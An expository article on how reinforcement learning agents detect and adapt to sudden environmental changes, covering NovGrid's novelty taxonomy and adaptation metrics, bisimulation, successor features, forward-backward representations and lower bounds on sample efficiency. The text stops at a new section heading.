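# Reinforcement learning and adaptation to an open world: what learned representations and policies can and cannot do when the environment changes

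## Reinforcement learning, changing environments and open worlds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act on its surroundings, called the environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns by finding behaviour that makes the total reward large. It is not given correct answers to copy. Agents trained this way have matched or beaten people at backgammon, Go, StarCraft II and the racing game Gran Turismo. Because agents learn from the results of their actions, advocates of reinforcement learning also recommend it for the harder problem of building machines that cope with a world that keeps changing.

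### How an agent learns from reward

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a small test world that illustrates these terms. An agent moves around a six-by-six grid that holds a yellow key, a blue key and a locked door, with the goal on the far side of the door. At each step the agent receives an observation of the grid and chooses an action, such as turning, stepping forward, picking something up or opening the door. The environment then returns a reward and the next observation. The reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal, when it is close to 1, or somewhat less if the agent took longer.

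The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The basic model assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that $P$ and $R$ stay the same over time. The last assumption, called stationarity, fails by definition in a changing world. Balloch (2024) sets out to relax it in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*.

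A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The quantity that a good policy maximises, on average, is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the task continues after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the task lasts $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps on average, and a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is discounted to about 0.37.

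A value function gives the expected return from a state, $V^\pi(s)$, or from a state and an action, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, if the agent follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. The values of the best policy obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best next action. After every step, Q-learning, a classic algorithm, moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the right-hand side of the equation. In the grid, the first time the agent happens to reach the goal, only the final step gains value. On later visits, the increase spreads back one step at a time, until picking up the yellow key on the other side of the door gains value too.

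Q-learning is model-free, so the agent never estimates $P$ or $R$. It stores no rule that yellow keys open doors, only higher values for states in which it holds the yellow key. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to, and plans with it. If the lock changes, the world model's prediction for "open the door while holding this key" is wrong, but most of its other predictions are still right. In the value table, the values for steps beyond the door stay correct, while every value along the old route up to and including opening the door is wrong, because each depends on the yellow key working.

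A table works for a small grid but not for video, where the agent hardly ever meets the same image twice. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, and trained it to play Atari video games from the screen. The input is a stack of four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three layers of image filters and a layer of 512 units process it, and a final layer gives one value for each available action. The activity of those 512 units is a representation, which here means the internal features that an agent computes from its observations and uses to compute its policy or value function.

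Reward shapes these features because training uses each error in predicted value to adjust the filters as well as the output. Mnih and colleagues examined the features learned for the game Space Invaders. Screens that look alike mostly had similar features, but so did some screens that look different and have about the same expected future reward, for example late in a level, when the player's protective bunkers hardly matter any more.

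### The claim that learned agents cope with change

Mnih and colleagues opened their paper by saying that agents in situations near real-world complexity must derive efficient representations from rich sensory input and "use these to generalize past experience to new situations". Their experiment tested a narrower kind of generalization. Their agent, DQN, used one algorithm and one set of settings for all 49 games, and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. But the team trained a separate network for each game, on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, so the new situations each network met were new screens of a game whose rules did not change.

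Silver and Sutton (2025) make a bolder version of the claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that agents that learn continually from their own experience will adapt when hardware breaks down, a pandemic changes society or a discovery changes technology, while a fixed system can become "maladapted to the changing world". The essay proposes a programme and reports no experiments on these cases. It also defines reinforcement learning broadly, to include any algorithm that learns by trial and error to reach a goal, whether by updating a network's weights or by adapting "in-context" through the record of recent events that the network takes as input.

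Mnih and colleagues wrote about applying old experience to new situations, which a policy could do with learning switched off. Silver and Sutton relied on new experience, which corrects the agent after the environment has changed. Evidence for one of these ideas gives little support to the other.

The record so far is a reason for caution about both. Gazi and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning has tended to succeed where the agent could practise at length, in the target environment or a faithful simulator, and where the environment's main variables and dynamics changed little. Their example is the Gran Turismo agent, which trained entirely in simulation and then raced champions with its policy frozen. The physics of the cars stayed the same even though the opponents varied from race to race. Silver and Sutton themselves say that agents from this period did not progress from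 closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

### Four kinds of change

New situations differ greatly in what they require of an agent. $M_c$ denotes the MDP that holds under condition $c$, and training covers some set of conditions.

The mildest case is a new instance of a familiar family. For example, an agent that has practised on thousands of grids gets one with the same rules but walls in different places. The condition $c$ is new but comes from the same source as the training conditions, and the hope is for zero-shot transfer, where the trained policy works without further training.

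In gradual drift, $P$ or $R$ changes a little at a time. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that learn when to send a person a prompt. People's habits and the technology around them shift over a few years, and a message that once got someone to go for a walk gradually stops working. Because the change doesn't happen on any single day, the agent has to keep adapting.

An environment can switch abruptly between conditions the agent already knows. For example, a delivery robot trained on both dry and wet floors may roll from one onto the other. Its policy already contains everything it needs, provided it can tell which condition it is in. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes the related case of recurring drift, in which an earlier condition returns and the task is to recall what worked before.

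Novelty is a change in the environment's rules or contents that neither the agent nor its designer anticipated. Balloch similarly defines it as a sudden, previously unseen change that no one could have anticipated. For example, if an agent has only known doors that open with the yellow key, a door that opens with the blue key is a novelty. The MDP after such a change lies outside the collection $M_c$.

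The same change can be novel to one agent and familiar to another, depending on how they were trained. If the designer shuffles the key colours during training, the changed lock is just another switch among known conditions. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines novelty relative to the agent, as something the agent has not experienced and cannot derive from what it knows. A novelty may also be irrelevant to the agent's task. For example, the height of a lamp is a new concept for a robot vacuum cleaner, but the robot does not need it to clean the floor.

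This makes novelty hard to test, because whoever writes the test has anticipated the change, and once the test is public, agent builders can anticipate it too. A published benchmark is still useful for measuring how an agent handles a change that the agent's designer chose not to prepare for, but this is a weaker test than one involving a change nobody anticipated.

### Closed and open worlds

In a closed world, the designer settles every relevant kind of object, action and rule before training. Goel, Tatiya and colleagues (2021), in *NovelGridworlds*, note that most AI research has assumed at least that the types of objects and their attributes are known in advance. In an open world, the agent can encounter kinds of objects, actions or rules that the designer did not provide for. Chess is a closed world. A world can also be uncertain and still closed, as in a card game where the deal is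 random but the rules list every card.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, defined open-world learning as a problem with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are an agent whose expertise lets it perform acceptably in some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes degrade its performance. The outputs are an account of when the changes occurred and revised expertise that restores acceptable performance. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. It strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propeller, and later approaches a volcanic vent, where upward currents push it about and chemical reactions wear down its batteries.

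Under this statement, the change must last, or there would be no point in learning it. It must also leave much of the old expertise intact, which is why Langley thinks starting from scratch would be wasteful. The agent must revise its expertise faster than the environment changes, so it has to learn from few observations. The statement covers only changes that make performance worse. It excludes the appearance of a new and better route, even though an agent that never finds the route gets less reward than it could.

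Langley grants that reinforcement learning could in principle tackle the problem, but objects that it needs too much training. An agent that needs millions of repeated runs is of little use at the bottom of the sea with no simulator. Better algorithms could in time answer this objection by needing fewer runs. A harder objection would be that the formalism cannot represent unforeseen events. Gazi and colleagues point out, in another context, that one can always define the state as the entire history so far, which makes the process Markov whatever happens. This preserves the mathematics but helps the agent less, because no history in training contained a blue key opening a door. If nobody had conceived of such an event, nobody could have assigned it a probability (economists call this Knightian uncertainty).

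### The door that changed its key

Back in the grid, the agent has trained until it reliably fetches the yellow key, opens the door and reaches the goal. Then the lock changes so that the blue key opens it instead of the yellow one. The picture of the grid looks the same as before, so the agent can discover the change only by trying a key in the lock. It now has four things to do.

The agent has to notice the change. An agent with a world model predicts that the door will open, so it gets a clear signal on the first attempt when the door stays shut. A model-free agent has less evidence, mainly the absence of a reward. If its policy is frozen, noticing the change would not help, and it may keep trying the yellow key until time runs out.

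The agent has to find out what changed. The door could be shut for many reasons: the yellow key may have broken, the door may have jammed for good, the "open" action may have stopped working, or the lock may now need both keys. Trying the blue key once would settle most of this, but long training has taught the agent that the blue key is worthless.

The agent has to act well again after the change. Knowing that the blue key works does not give it a policy for reaching the goal. The blue key may lie in the opposite corner, in which case the best route to the goal differs from the old one almost from the first step.

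The agent also has to keep the knowledge that still holds. Walls still block its way, keys still need picking up, and the goal is where it was. Cossu and colleagues distinguish changes that contradict earlier knowledge from changes that only extend it. The new lock contradicts one small piece of what the agent knows, and the agent should give up only that piece. Balloch gives the example of a commuter who meets roadworks. If the commuter cannot tell which parts of the route are disrupted, they will search for a new way to work more or less at random.

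The division follows Langley fairly closely. His proposed agent has a part that performs the task, a monitoring part that compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic part that generates and tests explanations, and a repair part that revises only the expertise at fault. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) describes how SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, separates detecting, characterising and adapting to novelty. SAIL-ON does not list preservation separately, though preservation may well determine how long adaptation takes.

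Finding out what has changed and acting well on that knowledge can be separated in experiments as well as in theory. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, changed the computer environments in which language-model agents carry out tasks, for instance by making a directory read-only. They ran each agent in the original environment, in the changed one, and in the changed one with a notice that stated the change but gave no advice. The total loss is the difference between the first two success rates, and the part that the notice recovers is due to not knowing what had changed. If an agent in the grid succeeded 95% of the time before the lock changed, 35% after, and 80% once told about the blue key, then ignorance of the change would account for 45 of the 60 lost points, and trouble acting on the information for the other 15. In the actual experiments,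 the notice recovered a substantial fraction of the loss across models.

### Sorting novelties

Balloch and colleagues sort novelties along three dimensions. A novelty concerns either objects or actions, that is, the things in the world or the way the agent's own moves work. It affects either a property of one thing (whether a door is locked) or a relation between things (which key fits which door). And it changes the set of available solutions in one of three ways. After a barrier novelty the best solutions are longer than before, after a shortcut novelty they are shorter, and after a delta novelty they are different but no longer or shorter. NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made examples, one of which works in both directions and so fills two places:

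| What changes | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, one thing | An unlocked door is now locked | The goal is somewhere else | A locked door is now unlocked |
| Object, relation | The door needs two keys | A different key opens the door | Lava no longer harms the agent |
| Action, one thing | Picking up takes two commands | The agent can handle only blue objects, where it once could handle only yellow | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |
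| Action, relation | Actions sometimes misfire | Carrying something changes how the agent moves | One forward command covers two squares |

The changed lock is thus a relational object novelty of the delta type. (A "shortcut novelty" is unrelated to the other common meaning of "shortcut", a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what makes it right.) The sorting is rough in places. For example, Balloch and colleagues describe the longer reach for picking things up as a change in a relational condition but classify it under single things.

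Of the three dimensions, the effect on solutions is probably the best guide to what an agent will find hard. An agent can notice a barrier because its old policy stops earning reward, but a shortcut novelty leaves that reward unchanged. When lava becomes harmless, for example, the long way round still earns what it did before, so an agent that has stopped exploring has no reason to step on the lava. Balloch tested this change on a set of exploration methods, which are rules for when an agent should try something other than its current best action. Agents using some of these methods found the new route and exceeded their earlier performance, while others never found it.

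By design, the scheme keeps the number of actions, the format of observations, the goal and its reward constant. An existing action may have a new effect, but no new actions are added. Goel, Tatiya and colleagues allow more kinds of change. In one of their novelties the agent gains a jump action, and in another an unfamiliar axe appears. A policy network with one output for each original action has no output for jumping. Under the definition of an open world given above, NovGrid covers new rules well, new objects in part, and new kinds of action not at all.

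### Measuring adaptation

Langley proposed plotting performance over time and marking the moments at which the experimenter changes something. The curve drops at each mark and climbs back as the agent adapts. NovGrid provides four measures that summarise such a curve, and an invented example shows how they work. Suppose the agent earned 0.95 per episode before the lock changed, an episode being one attempt at the task, and that an agent acting at random earns 0.02 in the changed grid. After the change, the learning agent's average reward per episode runs as follows:

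| Experience since the change | Reward per episode |
|---|---|
| None, learning switched off | 0.10 |
| One episode | 0.15 |
| 50,000 steps | 0.30 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.55 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.80 |
| 250,000 steps | 0.85 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.85 |

Resilience is the old policy's performance in the changed world before any adaptation, minus the random agent's, here 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. One-shot adaptive performance is the reward after a single episode of experience, here 0.15. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps until performance settles, here 250,000, and lower is better. Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level where performance settles, minus the random agent's, here 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83.

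Each of these measures can mislead when read alone. An agent that got stuck at 0.30 after 50,000 steps would do five times better on adaptive efficiency than the agent in the example. The example agent also ends 0.10 below its old level, even though the best solution after a delta novelty is as good as before. Only a comparison of its performance before the novelty with its final performance shows this loss.

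Balloch and colleagues took these measurements on an agent trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm. They then changed the key and let the agent keep learning without any special method for handling novelty. Resilience was 0.0531, so the old policy was almost useless in the new grid. They found the one-shot performance of 0.22 encouraging, though a score after one episode is noisy. The agent needed about 300,000 more steps to adapt to this one change, over half as many as in its original training. Its reward settled at around 0.8, below its earlier level.

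The curve cannot show what the agent was doing during those 300,000 steps. The agent may have been slow to try the blue key, or it may have tried it early and then spent most of the time unlearning the old route. Langley suggests separately recording how long an agent takes to detect a change and how fast it improves afterward. This works for agents that signal detection in some way, but a plain PPO agent does not.

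The four measures also don't directly test whether the agent kept what it knew. An agent may recover faster because it preserved knowledge, but also because of luck or good exploration. A direct test would return the agent to a door with the old yellow lock. Balloch and colleagues deliberately omit such a test. They score the agent only in the world it currently faces, and leave performance on earlier tasks to continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another.

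## What a learned representation carries over from past experience

When the lock changes, the agent's network still turns each picture of the grid into features, and both its old policy and whatever it learns next use those features. How much past experience helps therefore depends on what training happened to encode in them. If they encode which key the agent is holding, adapting to the new lock takes a small correction. If they encode only that the agent is holding some key, no policy computed from them can treat the yellow and blue keys differently.

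### Features that only predict value

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) calls the part of the network that turns observations into features the encoder. As in DQN, errors in predicted value also adjust the encoder, so the features of observations with different values become less alike. Nothing separates two observations if each action has the same value in both, so they may end up with the same features.

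Value-only features, bisimulation representations and successor features differ in what their training objectives require them to keep. Value-only features are learned only through the process just described, so they need to hold just enough information to compute the values of actions in the training task. For example, DQN has similar features for some Space Invaders screens that look different.

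Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can be in either of two rooms. Room X gives a reward of 0.9 on the next step, and then the episode ends. Room Y gives nothing on the next step and a reward of 1 on the step after, so its value is also 0.9. An encoder trained only to predict value can give both rooms the same features without losing accuracy. If room Y's reward is then removed, its value falls to 0 while room X's stays at 0.9, and the agent cannot represent the difference until its encoder changes. In practice, a network retains a good deal of information that its objective did not require, because nothing in training removed it, so it may not merge the rooms in this way.

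### Bisimulation

Bisimulation sets a stricter test for treating two states as one. States $s_i$ and $s_j$ belong to the same group if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_i,a) = R(s_j,a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid s_i,a) = P(G \mid s_j,a)$$

In words, the two states have the same immediate reward and the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. The definition is deliberately circular so that a difference counts if it affects reward now or leads to another difference that affects reward later. Rooms X and Y fail the test because their next rewards differ.

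Exact agreement is too brittle for continuous worlds, where a tiny difference in reward would split a group. A bisimulation metric instead measures how far apart two states are:

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \Big[ (1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d\big) \Big]$$

Here $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1. $W_1$ is the "earth mover" distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. With $c = 0.9$, a state that gives a reward of 1 and then ends is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 away from the end state, which gives no further reward. Room Y leads to the rewarding state and room X to the end state, so the distance between the rooms is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, although their values are equal. *MICo* (2021) notes more generally that bisimulation metrics capture information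 about the MDP beyond what value functions summarise. They also limit how much the best achievable values of two states can differ.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that the distance between two feature vectors approximates the bisimulation distance between the two observations. A driving agent's encoder should then represent the direction of the road and the positions of other cars, but not the clouds. When they played natural videos behind simulated robots, their agent handled the distraction considerably better than agents whose encoders had to reconstruct the image.

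### Successor features

Successor features separate what a policy will encounter from what the encounters are worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from features $\phi$ that describe each step and weights $w$ that price them, so that the reward is $r = \phi \cdot w$. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted sum of the features it can expect to collect:

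$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s,a\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The agent learns $\psi$ much as it would learn a value function, but with each feature in place of the reward. When the reward weights change, it multiplies the stored $\psi$ by the new weights $w$ to get the value of every old policy under the new reward.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork with food down one path and water down the other. The first feature is 1 on the step when the agent reaches food, the second is 1 on the step when it reaches water, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Policy A reaches the food on its third step, so its successor features are (0.9², 0) = (0.81, 0). Policy B reaches the water on its second step, so its successor features are (0, 0.9).

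| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry: $w$ = (1, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.45 | A |
| Thirsty: $w$ = (0.5, 1) | 0.405 | 0.9 | B |
| Thirsty, path to water blocked, as the agent computes it | 0.405 | 0.9 | B |
| Thirsty, path to water blocked, in fact | 0.405 | 0 | A would be right |

The switch from A to B in the second row takes two multiplications per policy and no new learning. Barreto and colleagues proved that if an agent in every state takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies, it does at least as well as each of those policies, apart from a penalty for errors in the stored values. It can do better than all of them, because different policies may be best in different states.

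They also bounded the loss relative to the best policy for the new reward. The bound shrinks as the new weights get closer to weights the agent has trained on, but it can be very loose. If the agent had learned B for $w$ = (0, 1), the bound would allow a loss of 10 in the thirsty case, where the agent could earn at most 0.9. The experiments are better evidence. In a four-room world where the rewards for objects changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks, successor-feature agents earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused old policies in another way. That agent in turn earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning.

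Now a rockfall blocks the first step of the path to the water. The stored $\psi$ for B is wrong, since B no longer leads to water, but the agent still computes 0.9 and chooses B. It can't detect the change from its estimate of $w$, because each failed step brings no water and no reward, which is consistent with $w$. Further learning corrects $\psi$ slowly, because each failure leaves the agent at the fork, where the new target is the old prediction discounted by one step. Even if every update replaces the old estimate with the target, the water entry falls only to 0.81, then 0.729 and so on. B looks better than A until the eighth failure, or until the 80th with a learning rate of 0.1.

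Barreto and colleagues note that the split between $\psi$ and $w$ lets an agent relearn only the part that changed. The weights $w$ are a short list of numbers that the agent can fit to observed rewards, but $\psi$ is a function of every state and action, and each stored policy has a separate $\psi$. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) observes that earlier work mostly assumed fixed transitions, and that $\psi$ itself has to adapt when transitions drift.

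So this representation handles changed rewards but fails under changed transitions. Even when only the rewards change, the features must record whatever the new reward depends on. If salt becomes valuable and no feature records salt, no choice of $w$ will make the agent look for it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly. These guarantees limit the loss in performance but do not supply the missing feature.

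### The argument from discarded distinctions

If either key opened the door during training, two states could differ only in whether the agent holds the yellow key and the blue one lies in the corner, or the reverse. Whatever the agent does, the two states bring the same rewards and lead to matching states, so they are bisimilar and a perfect bisimulation encoder gives them the same features. If the lock then changes to accept only the blue key, an agent holding the blue key should walk to the door, while an agent holding the yellow key should first go to the corner. A policy that receives the same features in both states must behave the same way in both, so it cannot make this distinction.

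The general argument runs as follows:

- Training gives an encoder reason to keep only the distinctions that mattered for reward during training.
- A policy cannot act on a distinction that its features do not contain.
- A change that nobody foresaw can make any distinction matter, including one that never mattered before.
- So a representation that keeps only what mattered in training will, after some changes, leave the agent unable to act well until the encoder itself changes.

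The conclusion follows, but the premises don't fit all agents equally well. The bisimulation objective demands that key colour disappear, since it sets the target distance to zero. A value-only objective merely permits this. A policy with memory might also get round the loss, for instance by recalling that it picked up its key in the left-hand corner. And the encoder can go on learning, which turns an impossibility into a cost. (Agents can also go wrong in the opposite way, as when an Atari player relies on a cue that only accompanies the right action. There the encoder has kept a distinction that the agent would do better without.)

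### Do richer features keep enough?

A natural remedy is to train the encoder on more than reward. It could learn to reconstruct its input or predict what comes next, or it could be pretrained on a large and varied dataset. An encoder trained to reconstruct the grid must keep the key's colour to reproduce it accurately. Features pretrained on ordinary photographs would very likely keep it too.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a representation shouldn't preserve everything the agent observes. Most of what a car's camera records is irrelevant to driving, and features that preserve all of it can distract the learner. Their case is persuasive as long as the irrelevant details stay irrelevant, but the argument from discarded distinctions applies when some of those details become relevant.

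Self-supervised objectives also differ from one another on this point. In self-prediction, the encoder learns features that, together with the action, let the agent predict its own next features. When either key works, features that record only "holding a key" are enough to predict both the next features and the reward perfectly. An encoder can therefore lose the key's colour and still satisfy both self-prediction and reward prediction, the two conditions by which Luo and colleagues characterise an abstraction of the bisimulation type.

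Luo and colleagues compared five methods based on bisimulation-like metrics with simpler agents, across 370 combinations of tasks and distracting noise. One of the simpler agents, which trained its encoder on the reinforcement learning objective alone, was surprisingly competitive. The method that did best on tasks without images owed its success largely to self-prediction and to normalising its features. When the team trained separate encoders on the metric objective alone, the metric added little. The theory of bisimulation therefore explains less of these agents' performance than one might expect. The noise in these tests was also irrelevant both during and after training, so an encoder that scored well by discarding it could still fail at the coloured lock.

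The standard bisimulation metric may also discard information it is meant to keep. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the metric cannot represent certain distinctive situations and traced the problem to its imprecise measure of reward differences.

### One representation for every reward

Forward-backward representations take the reply about as far as it can go. They are a form of successor features in which the agent learns the underlying features itself and prepares for every possible reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, begin with an agent that explores without any reward. It learns a forward function $F$, which describes where an action will lead, and a backward function $B$, which describes how states can be reached. Training fits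 their product to the discounted time that a policy will spend at each state and action, relative to how often that pair occurs in the data:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a')$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of the training data and the vector $z$ selects one policy from a family. When a reward $r$ arrives, the agent averages $r(s,a)\,B(s,a)$ over its data to get $z$. In each state it then takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. This works because the value of an action is the time spent in each place multiplied by the reward there. Summing over places turns $F \cdot B$ into $F \cdot z$, which is therefore the value function of the policy that $z$ selects. That policy always takes the action with the highest value according to its own value function, and so it is optimal. If training is perfect, this holds for every bounded reward.

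An exact forward-backward representation keeps key colour even if either key opened every door in training, since someone might later offer a reward for holding the blue one. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that the vectors in such a representation need at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions, and that every pair needs a vector that is not a combination of the others. A grid of 36 squares with four actions therefore requires at least 144 dimensions, and a continuous world requires infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount.

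How much this matters depends on which rewards people will want. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that an agent with limited dimensions treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. In a small maze, their 25-dimensional agent often stopped next to its goal. But they argue that four dimensions suffice for navigating a two-dimensional grid, and about 100 were enough for reaching positions in the video game Ms. Pacman from screen images. Zheng and colleagues got better results with a less ambitious variant, which learns the futures of one fixed policy and improves on it once, instead of learning all the best policies together. Its average performance on new rewards was 24% higher across ten simulated domains.

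*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines zero-shot reinforcement learning as performing optimally on any reward supplied at test time, with no further training, planning or fine-tuning.

The definition in that 2025 survey covers only new rewards, not environments whose transitions have changed, although the term "zero-shot" might suggest that it covers both.

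### Keeping the distinction is not enough

According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), zero-shot methods do well in simple environments but struggle with bodies that have many joints and fall over easily. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used recordings of human movement to guide the training of a forward-backward model, and ran it on a humanoid robot with 29 joints. With one network and no retraining, the robot could walk at a requested speed, sit, raise its arms or copy a dance. Adding the rewards for walking backwards and raising its arms made it do both at once. The robot also recovered from kicks and hard shoves.

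The team then fixed a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the vector $z$ computed in the usual way, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. A search for a better $z$, with the network's parameters unchanged, found one that kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The network therefore already contained a suitable behaviour, which is a point in favour of rich representations. But the usual calculation did not select that behaviour, and the search relied on trials in a simulator, so somebody presumably had to know about the weight and add it to the simulation. Training had also varied the masses of the robot's parts, so this kind of change had been largely anticipated.

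Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, identified a more basic problem with training forward-backward representations on data pooled from many versions of an environment. The versions differed in hidden ways, such as the positions of doors or the direction of the wind, so the same action on the same square could lead to different places. $F$ had no input that distinguished the versions, so it learned an average of their futures, and the resulting policy was poor even in versions from the training data. In a four-room maze it did no better than random actions.

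Their remedy was a second network that takes a short record of exploration in the current version and produces a vector describing how that version behaves. $F$ receives this vector as an extra input. The best variant also keeps the policies for different versions apart:

| Method in the four-room maze | Training layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| With a label for each training layout | 0.90 | 0.10 |
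| With an inferred description, policies kept apart | not compared here | 0.61 |

In the row with labels, the agent was told which layout it was in. It did very well on familiar layouts but was useless on new ones, because a label doesn't include where the walls are. An inferred description carries over to new layouts, at least when they vary in the same respects as the old ones. Bobrin and colleagues tested new walls, new wind directions and lower friction, which they acknowledge is a narrow range. None of the tests varied an aspect of the world that had been constant throughout training.

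These results answer part of the argument from discarded distinctions, because richer objectives can preserve key colour. But $F$ also records where actions led under the old transitions, so an agent that sees the blue key may still predict that it opens nothing. Unlike a learned dynamics model, which predicts one step at a time, $F$ incorporates the old lock's behaviour into its predictions for the whole route.

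### Good features and an exponential search

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that learning can be slow even when no needed feature is missing.

Their assumptions are generous to the agent. A task lasts $H$ steps with two actions at each, the transitions are deterministic, and the agent knows them in advance. Only the reward is unknown. The agent also receives a vector $x(s,a)$ of $d$ features for every state and action, and these features are good in a precise sense. For every policy and every step $h$ there are weights $\theta_h$ such that

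$$\big|Q_h^\pi(s,a) - \theta_h \cdot x(s,a)\big| \le \delta$$

for all states and actions. If the error $\delta$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{H/d}$, there are tasks in which any algorithm needs a number of trials exponential in $H$ to find, with 90% probability, a policy within 1/2 of the best. Total reward lies between 0 and 1, so that is a low bar.

The proof uses a tree in which each action leads left or right and exactly one state on the bottom level gives a reward of 1. With 21 levels, the bottom level has 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Each unsuccessful trial rules out one state, so an agent that tries them in turn needs about half a million trials on average.

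The proof uses features that can represent the best values accurately but don't help the agent learn them. It gives every state a random vector of length 1. In a space with enough dimensions, such vectors are almost perpendicular, and the number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to $H/\delta^2$, although the number of states grows as $2^H$. On each level, let $\theta_h$ be the vector of the one state on the winning path. Its dot product with itself is 1 and its dot product with every other vector is nearly 0, which matches the true best values to within $\delta$. But finding these weights requires identifying the winning state, and the vectors of losing states give almost no information about which state that is.

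Several added assumptions remove the difficulty:

- **No error at all.** If the features give the best values exactly and transitions are deterministic, the number of trials needed grows only polynomially. Exact equations pin the weights down. Once the agent knows the values in $d$ independent directions, it can calculate all the others, whereas a small permitted error leaves room for exponentially many nearly independent directions.
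- **A more accurate model.** It also suffices for the features to approximate the transition probabilities closely when the errors are added up over all next states. Small errors for each next state separately are not enough.
- **A good place to start.** Some algorithms succeed if the agent's starting states already cover the places that the best policy visits.
- **Demonstrations.** If the features can express the best policy and the agent can watch an expert follow it, simple imitation needs only polynomially many examples.

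Exact features do not help in the same way when they represent the best policy rather than its values. Du and colleagues proved that learning can still require exponentially many samples, even when the features separate the right action from the wrong one perfectly and by a clear margin. Such features guarantee only that a simple rule for choosing actions exists, which is much weaker than being able to compute what each action is worth.

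Du and colleagues maintain that their examples are not pathological, because almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. The features are not pathological, but the tree is an extreme task because it gives no sign of success before the last step. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee without showing that learning after a typical change takes exponentially long.

The success with changed rewards depended on the agent being given the new $w$ at the fork. In the tree, an agent with perfect successor features and the right $w$ would walk straight to the winning state, but an agent that has to discover $w$ must find that state first. A forward-backward agent that estimates $z$ from sampled rewards gets a vector of zeros until one of its samples includes the winning state. Stored knowledge of where actions lead is useful only once the agent has some indication of what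 to aim for. A single demonstration can provide that indication, and in the tree, one successful walk by an expert replaces half a million trials.

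## Why a policy that is best in training can fail in a new setting

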